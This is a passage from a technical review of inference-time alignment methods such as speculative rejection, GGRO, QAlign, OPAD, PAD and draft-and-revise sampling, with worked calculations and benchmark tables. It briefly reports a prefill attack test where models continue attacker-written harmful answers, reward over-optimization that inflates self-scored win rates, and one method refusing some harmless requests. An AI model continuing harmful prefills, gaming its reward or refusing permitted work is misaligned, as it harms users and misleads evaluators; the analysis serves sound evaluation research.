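Suppose the system starts 64 responses and drops the lower-scoring half after each quarter of their length. It writes the first quarter of 64 responses, the second quarter of 32, the third quarter of 16 and the last quarter of 8. This takes as many tokens as 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30 full responses. Only 8 responses are completed, so counting complete responses would understate the tokens generated by almost three quarters. The reward model also computes 120 scores, instead of the 64 needed if every response were completed before scoring, although most of the 120 are for shorter texts.

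If rewards follow a standard normal distribution, the expected best reward is 2.34 for 64 full responses and 2.04 for 30. Starting 64 responses and stopping some early is therefore better than finishing 30 if dropping the wrong ones lowers the expected best reward by less than 0.30. The size of that loss depends on how well early scores predict final ones.

In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024), Sun, Haider and colleagues drew 1,000 responses to one prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reward model's scores after 256 tokens correlated substantially with its final scores. Stopping every response whose early score was below that of the eventual winner would have saved about 85% of the tokens and still returned the same response, though a real system would not have that threshold in advance.

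Responses take up more memory as they grow, so a graphics processor (GPU) that can finish 120 at once can start thousands. Sun and colleagues' system starts as many responses as fit in memory. Whenever the memory is nearly full, it drops the lowest-scoring responses, a fixed share each time, and it continues until the remaining ones are complete.

They tested this on AlpacaFarm, a set of general requests, with three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three reward models. They measured compute in GPU time. With Llama-3-8B and the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, the method reached a reward on one GPU that best-of-N would have needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match. The reduction was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct because its short responses allowed fewer cuts.

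Some of the measured saving may come from differences in software. Sun and colleagues ran their method on their own efficient system, but ran best-of-N with a standard library function whose efficiency varies between models. Part of the saving comes from using memory that would otherwise sit idle. A busy service could fill that memory with other users' requests, so it would save only by generating fewer tokens.

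GPT-4-Turbo also compared the responses with those of best-of-120, using the ArmoRM reward model for selection. These are the length-controlled win rates, which adjust for the judge's liking for longer responses:

| Language model | Best-of-3,840 | Speculative rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 73% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58% | 78% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54% | 59% |

The result for Llama-3-8B is odd, because a method designed to imitate best-of-N with less computation should not beat a very large best-of-N by 20 points. The method may have won because early cuts favour responses that are good from the first sentence, which the final score alone does not reward.

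### Guiding by segment

A segment such as a sentence or clause gives the reward model more text to score than a single token does, and a system can still replace the segment before the response is complete. CARDS, a 2024 method, samples a segment, scores the text so far, and either accepts the segment or samples another. It ends each segment where the language model becomes uncertain about the next token, because that uncertainty often marks the start of a new idea.

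Tree methods keep several partial responses instead of one. TreeBoN (2024) generates a few continuations of each, discards the low-scoring ones and repeats. It uses token-level scores from a DPO-trained model. DARWIN (2025) periodically replaces low-scoring partial responses with copies of high-scoring ones. It also rewrites the user's instruction in several ways to make the responses more varied, so its gains do not come from reward guidance alone.

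GGRO tries to produce better candidates as well as choose among them. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, describe three steps:

1. The language model writes until its uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, passes a threshold.
2. GGRO computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the tokens, which estimates how the score would change if a different token stood in a given position. It uses this to choose one "nudging token" and inserts it.
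3. The language model continues from the inserted token. GGRO repeats this a few times and keeps the segment with the highest reward.

Lin and Zhang compared GGRO with earlier methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade responses to HH-RLHF prompts and an answer key to grade responses to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They measured the budget as running time on 100 prompts from each set.

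| Method | HH-RLHF score | Minutes | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 8.03 | – | 44.1% | – |
| ARGS | 8.12 | 212 | 51.4% | 1,455 |
| CARDS | 8.41 | 92 | 50.3% | 528 |
| Rejection sampling of whole responses | 8.57 | 100 | 53.2% | 567 |
| Best-of-64 | 8.67 | 201 | 52.5% | 1,293 |
| GGRO | 8.75 | 252 | 54.0% | 367 |

ARGS took slightly longer than best-of-64 and did worse on both sets. CARDS was about as fast as rejection sampling of whole responses, which draws responses until one is good enough, but it also did worse. In this comparison, the two methods that score fragments without changing how candidates are generated had no advantage over sampling complete responses.

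GGRO had the best results, though by small margins. It was slower than best-of-64 on the short HH-RLHF responses but more than three times as fast on MMLU-Pro, where Lin and Zhang set a higher threshold to make it intervene less often. Removing the gradient lowered GGRO's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by only about one point. With a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and a weaker reward model, GGRO scored the same as best-of-64 on HH-RLHF.

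The advantage was clearer on a safety test in which an attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and the language model continues it. The 8-billion-parameter model gave a harmful answer in 54% of cases without guidance, 47% with rejection sampling, 36% with CARDS, 34% with best-of-64 and 26% with GGRO. Correcting a response partway through is especially useful when its opening is already bad. But GGRO refused 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.4% for best-of-64.

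### Sampling from a reward-weighted distribution

All these methods score fragments. Another option is to score only complete responses, but to use each one to decide where to look next. QAlign, from Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, does this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a technique that samples from a complicated distribution by making a long series of small random changes. Its target is the reward-weighted distribution, in which the probability of a response y to prompt x is proportional to

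π(y|x) · exp(r(x,y) / β)

A response becomes more likely if its reward is high, but the reference model's own probabilities still count. A small β gives the reward more influence. QAlign starts from an ordinary response and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random position in the current response.
2. Keep the text before that position and let the reference model write a new ending.
3. Score the new complete response and accept it with probability min(1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) × old length / new length). If QAlign rejects it, the current response stays.

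Suppose the current answer to the timeline question has a reward of 0.8 and 100 tokens, and the new version has a reward of 0.1 and 80 tokens. With β = 1, the probability of accepting the worse version is e^(−0.7) × 100/80, or about 62%. Accepting some worse responses keeps the chain from getting stuck. The length ratio corrects for any given position being more likely to be chosen in a shorter response.

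The reference model's probabilities cancel out of the formula because the reference model writes the new endings. QAlign therefore only needs the reference model to continue a given text, so it could also work with a commercial model whose weights and probabilities are secret, if the provider lets users request such continuations.

QAlign chooses its final answer by agreement among the responses in the chain, not by highest reward. For questions with a definite answer, it takes a majority vote. For open-ended requests, it returns the response that shares the most wording with the others. A single response with an inflated reward therefore has little influence on the result.

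Faria and Smith first used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model they had trained for school mathematics. They plotted errors against computation, with up to 4,096 solutions per problem. On the GSM8K problem set, best-of-N was ahead at first but got worse as computation increased, while QAlign kept improving. On a variant of the problems with changed numbers and irrelevant clauses, QAlign only matched a majority vote that used no reward model.

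They then applied a general reward model to a version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model from 2024, that had not yet undergone preference training. With 1,024 solutions per question, QAlign averaged 67.1% accuracy over five benchmarks, compared with 53.5% for best-of-N. Most of that gap comes from how the final answer is chosen, because a plain majority vote already reached 62.3%. Reward-weighted sampling accounts for the other 4.8 points. A majority vote over the DPO-trained version of the same model reached 65.6% and slightly beat QAlign on three of the five benchmarks.

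For the same number of solutions, QAlign generates roughly half as many tokens as independent sampling, because it rewrites about half a response at each step on average. But its steps have to run one after another.

The target distribution also limits what QAlign can do. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a political question with a slant 90% of the time and neutrally 10% of the time. The user's reward is 1 for the slanted answer and 2 for the neutral one. With β = 1, the reward-weighted distribution gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time, while best-of-16 gives it 81% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore stretch the rewards before using them for guidance. Rewards above a threshold set for each prompt move towards a cap, and those below it move towards zero. This raised the average reward of ARGS on Qwen3-8B from 3.23 to 3.33, and GPT-4 rated the new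 responses at least as good as the originals in 66.7% of comparisons.

AISP, proposed by Kanai and colleagues, also learns from complete responses, but it changes the language model's internal signals instead of its text. Just before the model computes raw scores for the next token, it represents the text so far as a list of numbers. AISP adds random noise to this list at every position, which changes the response. It generates 32 responses, and the reward model scores them. AISP then averages the 32 noise patterns, giving more weight to those that led to high rewards, and centres the next round of noise on that average. After 32 rounds, it returns the highest-scoring of all 1,024 responses.

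Kanai and colleagues compared AISP with best-of-1,024, so both methods used the same number of samples. They tested three language models (Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-7B and Gemma3-4B) with two reward models (UltraRM and Eurus) on two datasets (HH-RLHF and SHP, which contains preferences from Reddit). AISP had the higher average reward in all 12 combinations, by 0.02 to 1.04, with the largest gains on SHP.

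The differences were smaller when GPT-4 judged the responses to 100 prompts in each of three trials. It favoured AISP in nine of the combinations and best-of-1,024 in one, with two exact ties. For Llama-3-8B with UltraRM on SHP, AISP raised the average reward by 0.99. A gap of that size on a single prompt would mean a labeller chooses the AISP response about 73% of the time. GPT-4 chose the AISP response 51% of the time and the best-of-1,024 response 42%, and called the rest draws.

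AISP's rounds also must run in sequence, and best-of-N performs better in the early rounds. A service can recover much of the lost time by processing several prompts at once. With four prompts at a time and 32 responses for each, AISP took 9.4 seconds per prompt and best-of-32 took 6.8. Grouping prompts of similar length cut AISP's time to 7.4 seconds. Unlike QAlign, AISP needs access to the language model's internals, so users of a closed commercial model cannot apply it themselves.

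## What does stating the preference in the prompt change, and can it replace reward guidance?

Adding "I prefer concise answers with references" to the timeline question lengthens the prompt by only a few tokens, so it takes far less compute than reward-guided decoding. It also changes the responses themselves, which selection does not.

### Shifting the distribution and selecting from it

Suppose again that the rewards for one prompt follow a standard normal distribution, and that adding the preference statement raises the average by 0.5 without changing the spread. A single response with the statement then has an expected reward of 0.50, slightly below the 0.56 expected from best-of-2 without it.

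The gains from stating the preference and from choosing the best of several responses add up. The best of 8 prompted responses has an expected reward of 1.92, compared with 1.77 for the best of 16 unprompted ones. Matching the best of 8 prompted responses takes 23 unprompted ones, and matching the best of 32 takes about 120. Stating the preference saves more samples at larger budgets because each extra sample adds less reward, while the prompt still adds 0.5.

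Stating the preference in the prompt can also make the responses more alike. If the model interprets "concise" the same way every time, it may produce fewer bad answers but also lose the unusually good ones. The last column of this table shows what happens if the spread falls from 1.0 to 0.6.

| N | Expected best, unprompted | Prompted, same spread | Prompted, spread of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
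| 4 | 1.03 | 1.53 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.92 | 1.35 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 1.56 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.84 | 1.91 |

With the narrower spread, unprompted sampling overtakes prompted sampling at N = 6. In general, if stating the preference raises the average by d and reduces the spread from 1 to s, it stops helping once the expected best of N standard normal draws exceeds d/(1−s). Here that threshold is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. A spread of 0.8 would put the crossover at almost 100 samples. A developer who tests a preference statement on single responses could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about its effect on best-of-64.

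These figures are based on the assumption that the reward measures what the user asked for. If the reward model never receives the stated preference, asking for brevity can lower the average reward even though the user gets better answers. Ye and Ng measured the gap between prompted and unprompted sampling while testing drafting and revising.

Stating the preference in the prompt matters most for answers that the model almost never writes. It can make a response more than N times as likely, which selecting from N samples cannot do. In the earlier example, where one timeline answer in 1,000 had reliable references, it took almost 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If asking for references raises the share of such answers to one in five, 14 samples are enough. The number of samples needed depends on how much probability the language model already gives to high-quality responses,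 which *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) calls coverage.

A developer can also raise coverage by putting examples in the prompt, which is known as in-context learning. *Best-of-Better-N* (Lei, Hsu and Chen, 2026) describes BoBN, a method that retrieves high-reward examples relevant to the current request. The reference model rewrites these examples in the format and style of the task, then generates N responses with them in its prompt. Lei and colleagues report that BoBN improves results at the same N and matches earlier results with a smaller N. They tested it on safety and mathematics, where people largely agree on what a good answer is, so the results don't show how well it would serve users who want different things.

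### Amplifying a stated principle

A model may follow a preference statement only halfway. Principle-guided decoding, or OPAD, exaggerates whatever effect the statement has. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, run the language model twice for every token, once with the statement z in the prompt and once without it. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities serves as the reward for a token:

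r(token) = log [π(token | x, z, text so far) / π(token | x, text so far)]

OPAD then chooses tokens according to

p(token) ∝ π(token | x, z, text so far) · exp(r(token) / β)

Zhu and colleagues' formula for r also adds the log ratio for the previous token. As written, that term cancels out, because the previous token is already fixed and the term is therefore the same for every candidate.

Suppose the timeline answer can begin with "According" or "A", with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 when the prompt asks for references and 0.2 and 0.8 when it doesn't. The request doubles the probability of "According" and cuts that of "A" by a quarter. With β = 1, OPAD multiplies 0.4 and 0.6 by these ratios, 2 and 0.75, and rescales the results to 0.64 and 0.36. Greedy decoding would then start with "According", whereas with the prompt alone it would start with "A".

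OPAD uses no reward model, so it has no outside source of information about what the user wants. If the language model misinterprets the stated preference, OPAD amplifies the error. According to Zhu and colleagues, OPAD works only if the model already has the knowledge to answer but follows the instruction incompletely when it is only given in the prompt.

The OPAD experiments used two models from 2023, 400 prompts per dataset, and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that OPAD won and lost. The rest were ties.

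| Model and task | Against the principle in the prompt | Against best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, dialogue | 36 won, 24 lost | 25 won, 36 lost |
| Mistral-7B, dialogue | 38 won, 22 lost | 30 won, 26 lost |
| Vicuna-7B, summaries | 35 won, 26 lost | 26 won, 24 lost |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | 39 won, 31 lost | 29 won, 36 lost |

OPAD beat plain prompting in all four cases and split the four comparisons with best-of-16. It takes about twice as long per token as ordinary decoding, while best-of-16 has to generate and score 16 responses. Best-of-16 was a strong baseline because its reward model had been trained on data from both tasks.

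OPAD's advantage depends on how well the model already follows instructions. In a test on personal preferences, each statement assigned the model a role, such as "an experienced researcher", and Llama-3-70B judged the responses. Compared with only putting the same statement in the prompt, OPAD won 30% and lost 23% of comparisons with Pythia-2.8B, a small model. It won 56% and lost 8% with Vicuna-7B, but won 40% and lost 13% with Vicuna-33B. Zhu and colleagues explain that small models cannot respond well and large ones already follow the statement. On general dialogue with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024), which had much more preference training than Vicuna, OPAD won 20% and lost 17%. If this pattern continues, amplifying the stated preference should add little to current models on ordinary requests.

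Stronger amplification can also make responses worse. On the personal preferences, OPAD won 56% and lost 7% of comparisons at β = 2, but won 39% and lost 49% at the stronger setting of β = 0.5. Zhu and colleagues warn that strictly following a principle can make text rigid and formulaic.

In the same experiments, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OPAD won 73% of comparisons against the bare request, 71% against a prompt containing five examples, and only 35% against a prompt containing the stated preference. Judging from this indirect comparison, the examples seem to have added very little and the statement a lot. This makes sense for a role, which a sentence can describe completely, but a user's writing style is harder to describe.

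### Guidance from a reward model that receives the preference

PAD is closer to the reward-guided decoding methods that choose each token by its score. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, trained a reward model that receives the preference statement and converts it into a list of weights, w. The same model also describes each candidate token by a list of features, φ. PAD picks the token with the highest

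log π(token | text so far) + β · w·φ(token)

where w·φ multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. A new preference changes only the weights, so one reward model can serve many users, including users whose preferences did not appear in training.

Chen and colleagues included a prompting baseline, which many studies of guided decoding leave out. They used a version of Llama-3-8B without preference training and asked it for helpful, harmless or humorous responses. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with those of the unadapted model.

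| Preference | Dataset | Statement in the prompt | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | P-Soups | 70% | 74% |
| Harmless | P-Soups | 90% | 92% |
| Humorous | P-Soups | 74% | 88% |
| Helpful | HelpSteer | 56% | 62% |
| Harmless | HelpSteer | 82% | 87% |
| Humorous | HelpSteer | 86% | 92% |

Averaged over the three preferences, PAD's win rate was 84% on P-Soups, compared with 78% for prompting, and 80% on HelpSteer, compared with 75%. Prompting therefore achieved most of the improvement. GPT-4 did not compare PAD with prompting directly, so these differences are only indirect evidence that people would prefer PAD's responses.

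PAD's advantage over prompting appears much larger in the reward scores. On P-Soups, the average reward was 0.32 for the unadapted model, 0.30 with prompting and 1.28 with PAD. About five sixths of PAD's gain came from humour, where its score rose from −0.93 to 1.50. Prompting raised the humour score only to −0.79, yet GPT-4 chose the prompted responses over the unadapted ones 74% of the time, so the two measures evidently differ on whether the prompt worked.

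PAD takes two to three times as long as greedy decoding and needs about 17 gigabytes of extra memory. In PAD's formula, the preference affects the reward model but not the language model's own probabilities. The experiment therefore compares guidance with prompting and does not test whether guidance would improve a model that already has the preference in its prompt.

### Titles written by the users themselves

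A judge such as GPT-4 can only estimate what a user would like. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead compared generated text with what each user had actually written.

Rezk and colleagues' benchmark, Pref-LaMP, uses abstracts and titles written by researchers. The language model receives an abstract and writes a title, which is scored on its similarity to the researcher's own. The main measure is ROUGE-1, which counts shared words on a scale from 0 to 100. For training, the researcher's title counts as the preferred response and the title of a similar paper as the rejected one. Rezk and colleagues first tried rejected titles written by a language model, but simple classifiers could recognize these by signs of machine writing instead of by preference.

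The dataset has 485 researchers for training and 126 for testing, with about 49 comparisons each. The method is adapted to each test researcher with part of their data and evaluated on the rest.

Rezk and colleagues guided Qwen2.5 models (2024) of four sizes with ARGS, using nine reward models. Three were trained on all users' comparisons together, without information about who the user was. The other six were personalized. For example, LoRE learns a few shared reward functions and gives each user a different mixture of them, while MPU trains a small separate network for each user.

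The alternative was in-context learning. The prompt contained eight of the researcher's earlier comparisons, either chosen at random or retrieved because they resembled the new abstract. These are the ROUGE-1 scores, where "best guided" is whichever of the nine reward models did best at that size:

| Model size (parameters) | Unadapted | Best guided | Random examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
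| 0.5 billion | 40.32 | 41.40 | 38.17 | 39.95 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.83 | 45.47 | 43.09 | 43.96 |
| 3 billion | 44.86 | 45.16 | 45.63 | 46.82 |
| 7 billion | 45.46 | 45.97 | 47.42 | 48.90 |

The smallest model did slightly better without retrieved examples. At 7 billion parameters, retrieved examples raised the score by 3.44 points, while the best reward guidance raised it by 0.51. The true gap is probably a little larger, because the guidance figure comes from the best of nine reward models, picked after seeing the results.

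The small gain from guidance did not come from personalization. At 7 billion parameters, LoRE scored 45.97 and a reward model with no information about the user scored 45.96. At 1.5 billion parameters, three reward models that ranked titles correctly 66%, 67% and 85% of the time all led to the same score, 45.47. This suggests that the choice of reward model hardly affected the titles.

A more accurate reward model therefore did not guarantee better titles, possibly in part because of how Rezk and colleagues built the comparisons. Each rejected title comes from a different paper, so a reward model can often identify it by its poor fit with the abstract, without learning anything about the researcher's taste. That would explain how a reward model with no information about the user reached 85% accuracy.

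Rezk and colleagues also checked whether ARGS's combined score ranked existing responses correctly. On a dataset of simple stylistic preferences about summaries, guidance with LoRE ranked about 81% of pairs correctly, compared with 62% to 65% for the language model alone, so personalized guidance can pick up a simple preference. But on PRISM, where people from many backgrounds rated conversations, no personalized reward model ranked responses as accurately as one trained on everyone's preferences.

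### Guided titles scored by their own reward model

Many studies of reward-guided decoding score the output with the same reward model that guided it. Rezk and colleagues repeated this practice to see what it would have shown. For each method, the reward model compared its own guided titles with unguided ones. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model include:

| Reward model | Win rate by its own scores | Change in ROUGE-1 |
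|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone, scores the last token | 99.9% | +0.50 |
| GenARM, trained on everyone, scores each token | 99.8% | −0.29 |
| LoRE-Alt, personalized | 96.3% | −4.39 |
| Trained on everyone, averages over all tokens | 84.4% | −6.55 |
| LoRE, personalized | 73.7% | +0.51 |
| VPL, personalized | 48.4% | −7.89 |

With smaller language models, GenARM had a 100% win rate by its own scores. At 3 billion parameters, this win rate came with a 1.56-point drop in ROUGE-1. LoRE had a much lower win rate but produced titles closer to the real ones.

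As with best-of-N, a high win rate is not evidence of better text when the same reward model both guides sampling and scores the results. If guidance made a small change to every title, such as different punctuation, and the reward model gave the changed titles higher scores, they would win every comparison.

Across the methods, the rank correlation between these win rates and ROUGE-1 ranged from −0.19 to −0.03. Rezk and colleagues see the negative values as a sign of reward over-optimization. Correlations this weak, across so few methods, don't establish a negative relationship, but they don't support choosing a method by its win rate either.

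### What the title experiment leaves open

Rezk and colleagues recommend in-context learning over personalized reward models for language models with at least 3 billion parameters. Their results support this when the task is writing titles and the alternative is ARGS, but several features of the experiment limit how well the advice generalizes.

The prompts gave example titles rather than stating a preference. Eight titles can convey habits that the researcher could not easily describe, such as a liking for colons or questions. They also show what a title should look like. Retrieved titles may share technical terms with the new paper, which raises ROUGE-1 whatever the researcher's style. Random examples accounted for 1.96 of the 3.44 points gained at 7 billion parameters, and retrieval for the other 1.48. No baseline used another researcher's titles, so it is unclear how much of the gain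 was specific to the researcher.

The reward models were all built on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, even when they guided one with 7 billion. The language model that processed the examples in the prompt therefore got larger across the experiments, but the reward model that scored the tokens did not. A larger reward model might have narrowed the gap.

Titles are also short, and each is compared with a single correct answer, so an excellent title with different words would score badly. Rezk and colleagues did not test best-of-N because they considered it too slow for personalized text. Their results are evidence against guiding each token with these reward models, but they don't show whether selecting among complete titles would help.

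### Learning from a user's choices

Most chatbot users leave no collection of their own answers, but they may leave a history of choices, such as which of two responses they preferred. *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* (2025) tests whether language models can use such a history in the prompt. In its synthetic test, each candidate response is right for some users and wrong for others, so a model cannot choose correctly by judging general quality. Models without special training struggled both to predict which response a user would prefer and to write a response that the user would prefer. The study concludes that fine-tuning is "almost necessary" and that it lets models with 7 or 8 billion parameters outperform off-the-shelf ones.

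This is compatible with the title experiment. A researcher's own titles are examples of the desired output that the model can imitate. If the model is only shown which of two responses a user chose, it has to work out which of their many differences mattered.

EXACT does part of that work in advance. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, describe it as decoding-time personalization, but it personalizes only by changing the prompt:

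1. It starts from a list of 42 attributes, such as "concise", "formal" and "empathetic".
2. For each of the user's past choices, it finds three attributes that, when added to the prompt, most increase the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.
3. For a new request, it finds the most similar past request and adds that request's attributes to the prompt.

The result is a preference statement that the system infers from the user's behaviour. It can vary between requests, as people's preferences can. One user in Yu and colleagues' data preferred numbered steps for cooking lasagne but flowing prose for advice on last-minute studying, so a fixed statement such as "I prefer numbered steps" would have been wrong for the second request.

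Yu and colleagues compared EXACT with three alternatives: the full history of choices in the prompt, a separate reward model for each user, and Drift, which adjusts token probabilities during decoding. They first measured how often each method ranked a user's preferred response above the rejected one. On PRISM with Llama-3.1-8B, the history in the prompt scored 57%, the reward model 55%, Drift 59% and EXACT 67%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the raw history helped little here too.

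They then generated new summaries, and Gemini 3 Flash judged which response better suited the user, given that user's past choices. These are the win rates against the plain language model:

| Language model | Drift | Reward model per user | EXACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 64% | 74% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66% | 67% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 71% | 72% |

The test covered 10 users with 15 requests each. With 150 comparisons, chance can easily produce differences of three or four points, so EXACT's lead on Qwen2.5 means little. Its lead on Gemma-2 is more convincing. The experiment also puts reward models at a disadvantage, since each had to learn from only one user's choices, which on PRISM meant about 16 comparisons. The results are therefore evidence for well-chosen prompting over personalized reward models when data is scarce. They are not evidence for reward guidance, though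 EXACT's description might suggest they are.

### Selecting among responses that already have the preference

Prompting and reward guidance can also be combined by putting the user's information in the prompt, drawing many responses and selecting the best. Ma, Zhang and Zhao tested this on nine datasets in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (September 2026). One uses the same task as Pref-LaMP, writing the title of a researcher's paper from its abstract. The others include news headlines, long answers to personal questions, and explanations of why a product suits a customer.

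Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated every response with the user's profile in its prompt. For titles, the profile was three of the researcher's earlier abstracts with their titles. The N = 1 result is therefore a prompting baseline, and any improvement at larger N comes from selection.

Ma and colleagues first measured the most that selection could gain. They picked the response closest to the user's real text, which a working system could not do, and the score kept rising up to N = 64 candidates. They then selected responses using four general reward models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the user's profile in its input. With 64 candidate titles, the best of the four achieved only 2% of the possible gain. On the long answers it did no better than a single response, and its best result on any dataset was 23% of the possible gain. With two of the reward models, the selected titles got clearly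 worse as N grew.

These results cover the case that Rezk and colleagues left out. Once a researcher's earlier titles are in the prompt, best-of-64 with a general reward model adds almost nothing. All 64 generated titles are fluent and relevant, so a model that scores general quality has little basis for choosing among them.

A small model trained for the purpose did much better. Ma and colleagues generated a pool of responses to each training prompt and measured how closely each matched the user's real text. They then trained a network with 2.8 million parameters to predict that similarity. The network uses the internal representations that the language model has already computed for the request, the profile and the response, rather than reading the text itself. Scoring therefore takes about one ten-thousandth of the time an 8-billion-parameter reward model needs.

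This ranker beat all four general reward models on all nine datasets. On news headlines, selecting from 64 responses raised the similarity score from 14.4 to 15.9 out of 100. A larger version with 30 million parameters achieved 12% to 66% of the possible gain, depending on the dataset. One of the general reward models, fine-tuned on the same kind of data, achieved 22% to 70%, so model size mattered much less than training on the right comparisons.

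The ranker can also steer a single response while the language model writes it, intervening only where the next token is uncertain. On short texts and long answers, this worked about as well on average as selecting the best of two to four responses, but on headlines it was worse than ordinary sampling.

Ma and colleagues then gave their ranker and several personalized reward models the wrong user's information. On the product explanations, this changed the trained methods' scores by at most 0.08 points out of 100. Selection still improved the responses, but it hardly depended on who the user was. The prompt had already personalized the responses, and the ranker selected the ones that people in general were more likely to have written.

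Some of the possible gain may also have little to do with users' preferences, because one of 64 titles will match the real title's wording more closely by luck, and picking it counts as an improvement. The ranker also did best on BLEU, which it had not trained on, but BLEU measures shared wording too. Ma and colleagues left a study with human readers for later.

Their ranker also needs many examples of text that users wrote themselves, and none exist for requests like the timeline question. A developer who has only a general reward model can still expect selection to help when the model was trained on similar requests, as it was in Zhu and colleagues' dialogue and summary tests. For preferences that differ between users, these experiments support putting the preference or examples in the prompt first, then checking whether the reward model can distinguish between the resulting responses.

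## Does splitting the budget between drafts and revisions beat independent sampling?

A preference statement in the prompt improves every response to the timeline question, but each response is still sampled independently, so the 32nd doesn't build on the 31 before it. Ye and Ng's Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling (PRS) instead spends part of the budget finding a good draft and the rest revising it.

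### How PRS spends 32 responses

In the earlier example, PRS generated 16 drafts, a critique of the best one, and 16 revisions. The general form, PRS(N₀,N₁), generates N₀ drafts and N₁ revisions, for a total of N responses. The drafts come from π(y|x,z). The revisions come from π(y|x,z,y*,f), where y* is the draft with the highest reward and f is an optional critique. No revision has another revision in its prompt. PRS returns the highest-scoring of all N responses. It can also add layers that each revise the best response so far.

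The usual setting is an even split, which is PRS(16,16) for N = 32. PRS(32,0) makes no revisions, so it is the same as prompted random sampling. PRS(0,32) generates one draft and revises it 32 times, for a total of 33 responses.

Suppose that the timeline question and its preference statement take up 50 tokens, an answer 250 and a critique 150. If we ignore the wording of the instructions for critiques and revisions, the two main options compare as follows:

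| | PRS(32,0) | PRS(16,16) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete responses | 32 | 32 |
| Critiques | 0 | 1 |
| Calls to the language model | 32 | 33 |
| Reward scores | 32 | 32 |
| Rounds of writing in sequence | 1 | 3 |
| Tokens written | 8,000 | 8,150 |
| Tokens read | 1,600 | 8,300 |

The extra critique adds few tokens. The total is 1.7 times that of PRS(32,0), mostly because the model processes the draft and the critique again for every revision. Since all 16 revisions share one prompt, a system that processes each shared prompt only once would cut the ratio to about 1.1.

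The PRS project page describes the method as more compute-efficient because Ye and Ng found that it reached the same reward with fewer samples. But fewer samples don't necessarily mean less computation. *Multi-Agent Sampling* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with the same first author, estimated the arithmetic operations each method needed. With the same number of responses, PRS needed 1.5 times as many operations as unprompted random sampling on general instructions and about 1.7 times as many on translation.

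### When a revision is worth more than another draft

PRS(16,16) replaces 16 of 32 independent drafts with revisions, so it helps only if a revision is more likely than a fresh draft to get a very high score. Suppose the rewards of prompted drafts follow a standard normal distribution, and the rewards of revisions of the best draft follow a normal distribution with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.8. The expected best of 16 revisions is then 1.0 + 0.8 × 1.77 = 2.41, compared with 2.07 for the best of 32 drafts. PRS can also choose from its 16 original drafts, which raises its expected best to 2.48. Independent sampling would need more than 90 drafts to match that.

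The best of the 16 drafts has an expected reward of 1.77, so the average revision in this example is worse than the draft it started from. Only about one revision in six scores above 1.77, but that is enough because PRS needs only one excellent revision among 16 and discards the rest.

The advantage disappears if the revisions are too weak or too similar to one another:

| Average of revisions | Spread of revisions | Expected best of 16 revisions | Expected best of all 32 responses |
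|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.41 | 2.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.81 | 2.07 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.71 | 1.97 |

When revision scores have a spread of 0.8, the average revision must be about 0.4 standard deviations better than the average draft for PRS to match 32 independent drafts. Below that, independent sampling does better. With a spread of 0.4, PRS does worse than independent sampling even when the average revision is one standard deviation better than the average draft.

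A model might change only a few words when it revises. If the revisions' scores cluster around the best draft's score with a spread of 0.1, the expected best score is 1.94, again below the 2.07 from independent sampling. Revising beats independent sampling only if the spread exceeds about 0.17. Raising the temperature for revisions could increase it.

### Rewards on nine models

Ye and Ng compared the methods on nine open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral-7B, Vicuna and Tulu 2. They used 100 general instructions, budgets from 8 to 128 responses, and the preference statement for informative, detailed and in-depth answers. UltraRM-13B was used both to choose the drafts and to compute the final scores, which were averages of the three highest rewards for each prompt.

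PRS with an even split had higher rewards than prompted random sampling, which had higher rewards than unprompted random sampling. Adding one sentence to the prompt accounts for the substantial gap between the two random sampling methods. The gap between PRS and prompted random sampling is evidence for revision, at least as measured by UltraRM. However, this is a favourable case for revision, because UltraRM already rewards detail and the instructions for both drafts and revisions asked for it.

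PRS's lead grew with the budget. In the worked example it would shrink slightly, because the revisions average 1.0 however good the draft is. The growing lead suggests that better drafts produce better revisions, since the best of 64 drafts is a better starting point than the best of 4. PRS(0,N) uses almost the whole budget for revisions but starts from an unselected draft. It did much worse than the even split, which also suggests that the quality of the draft affects the revisions.

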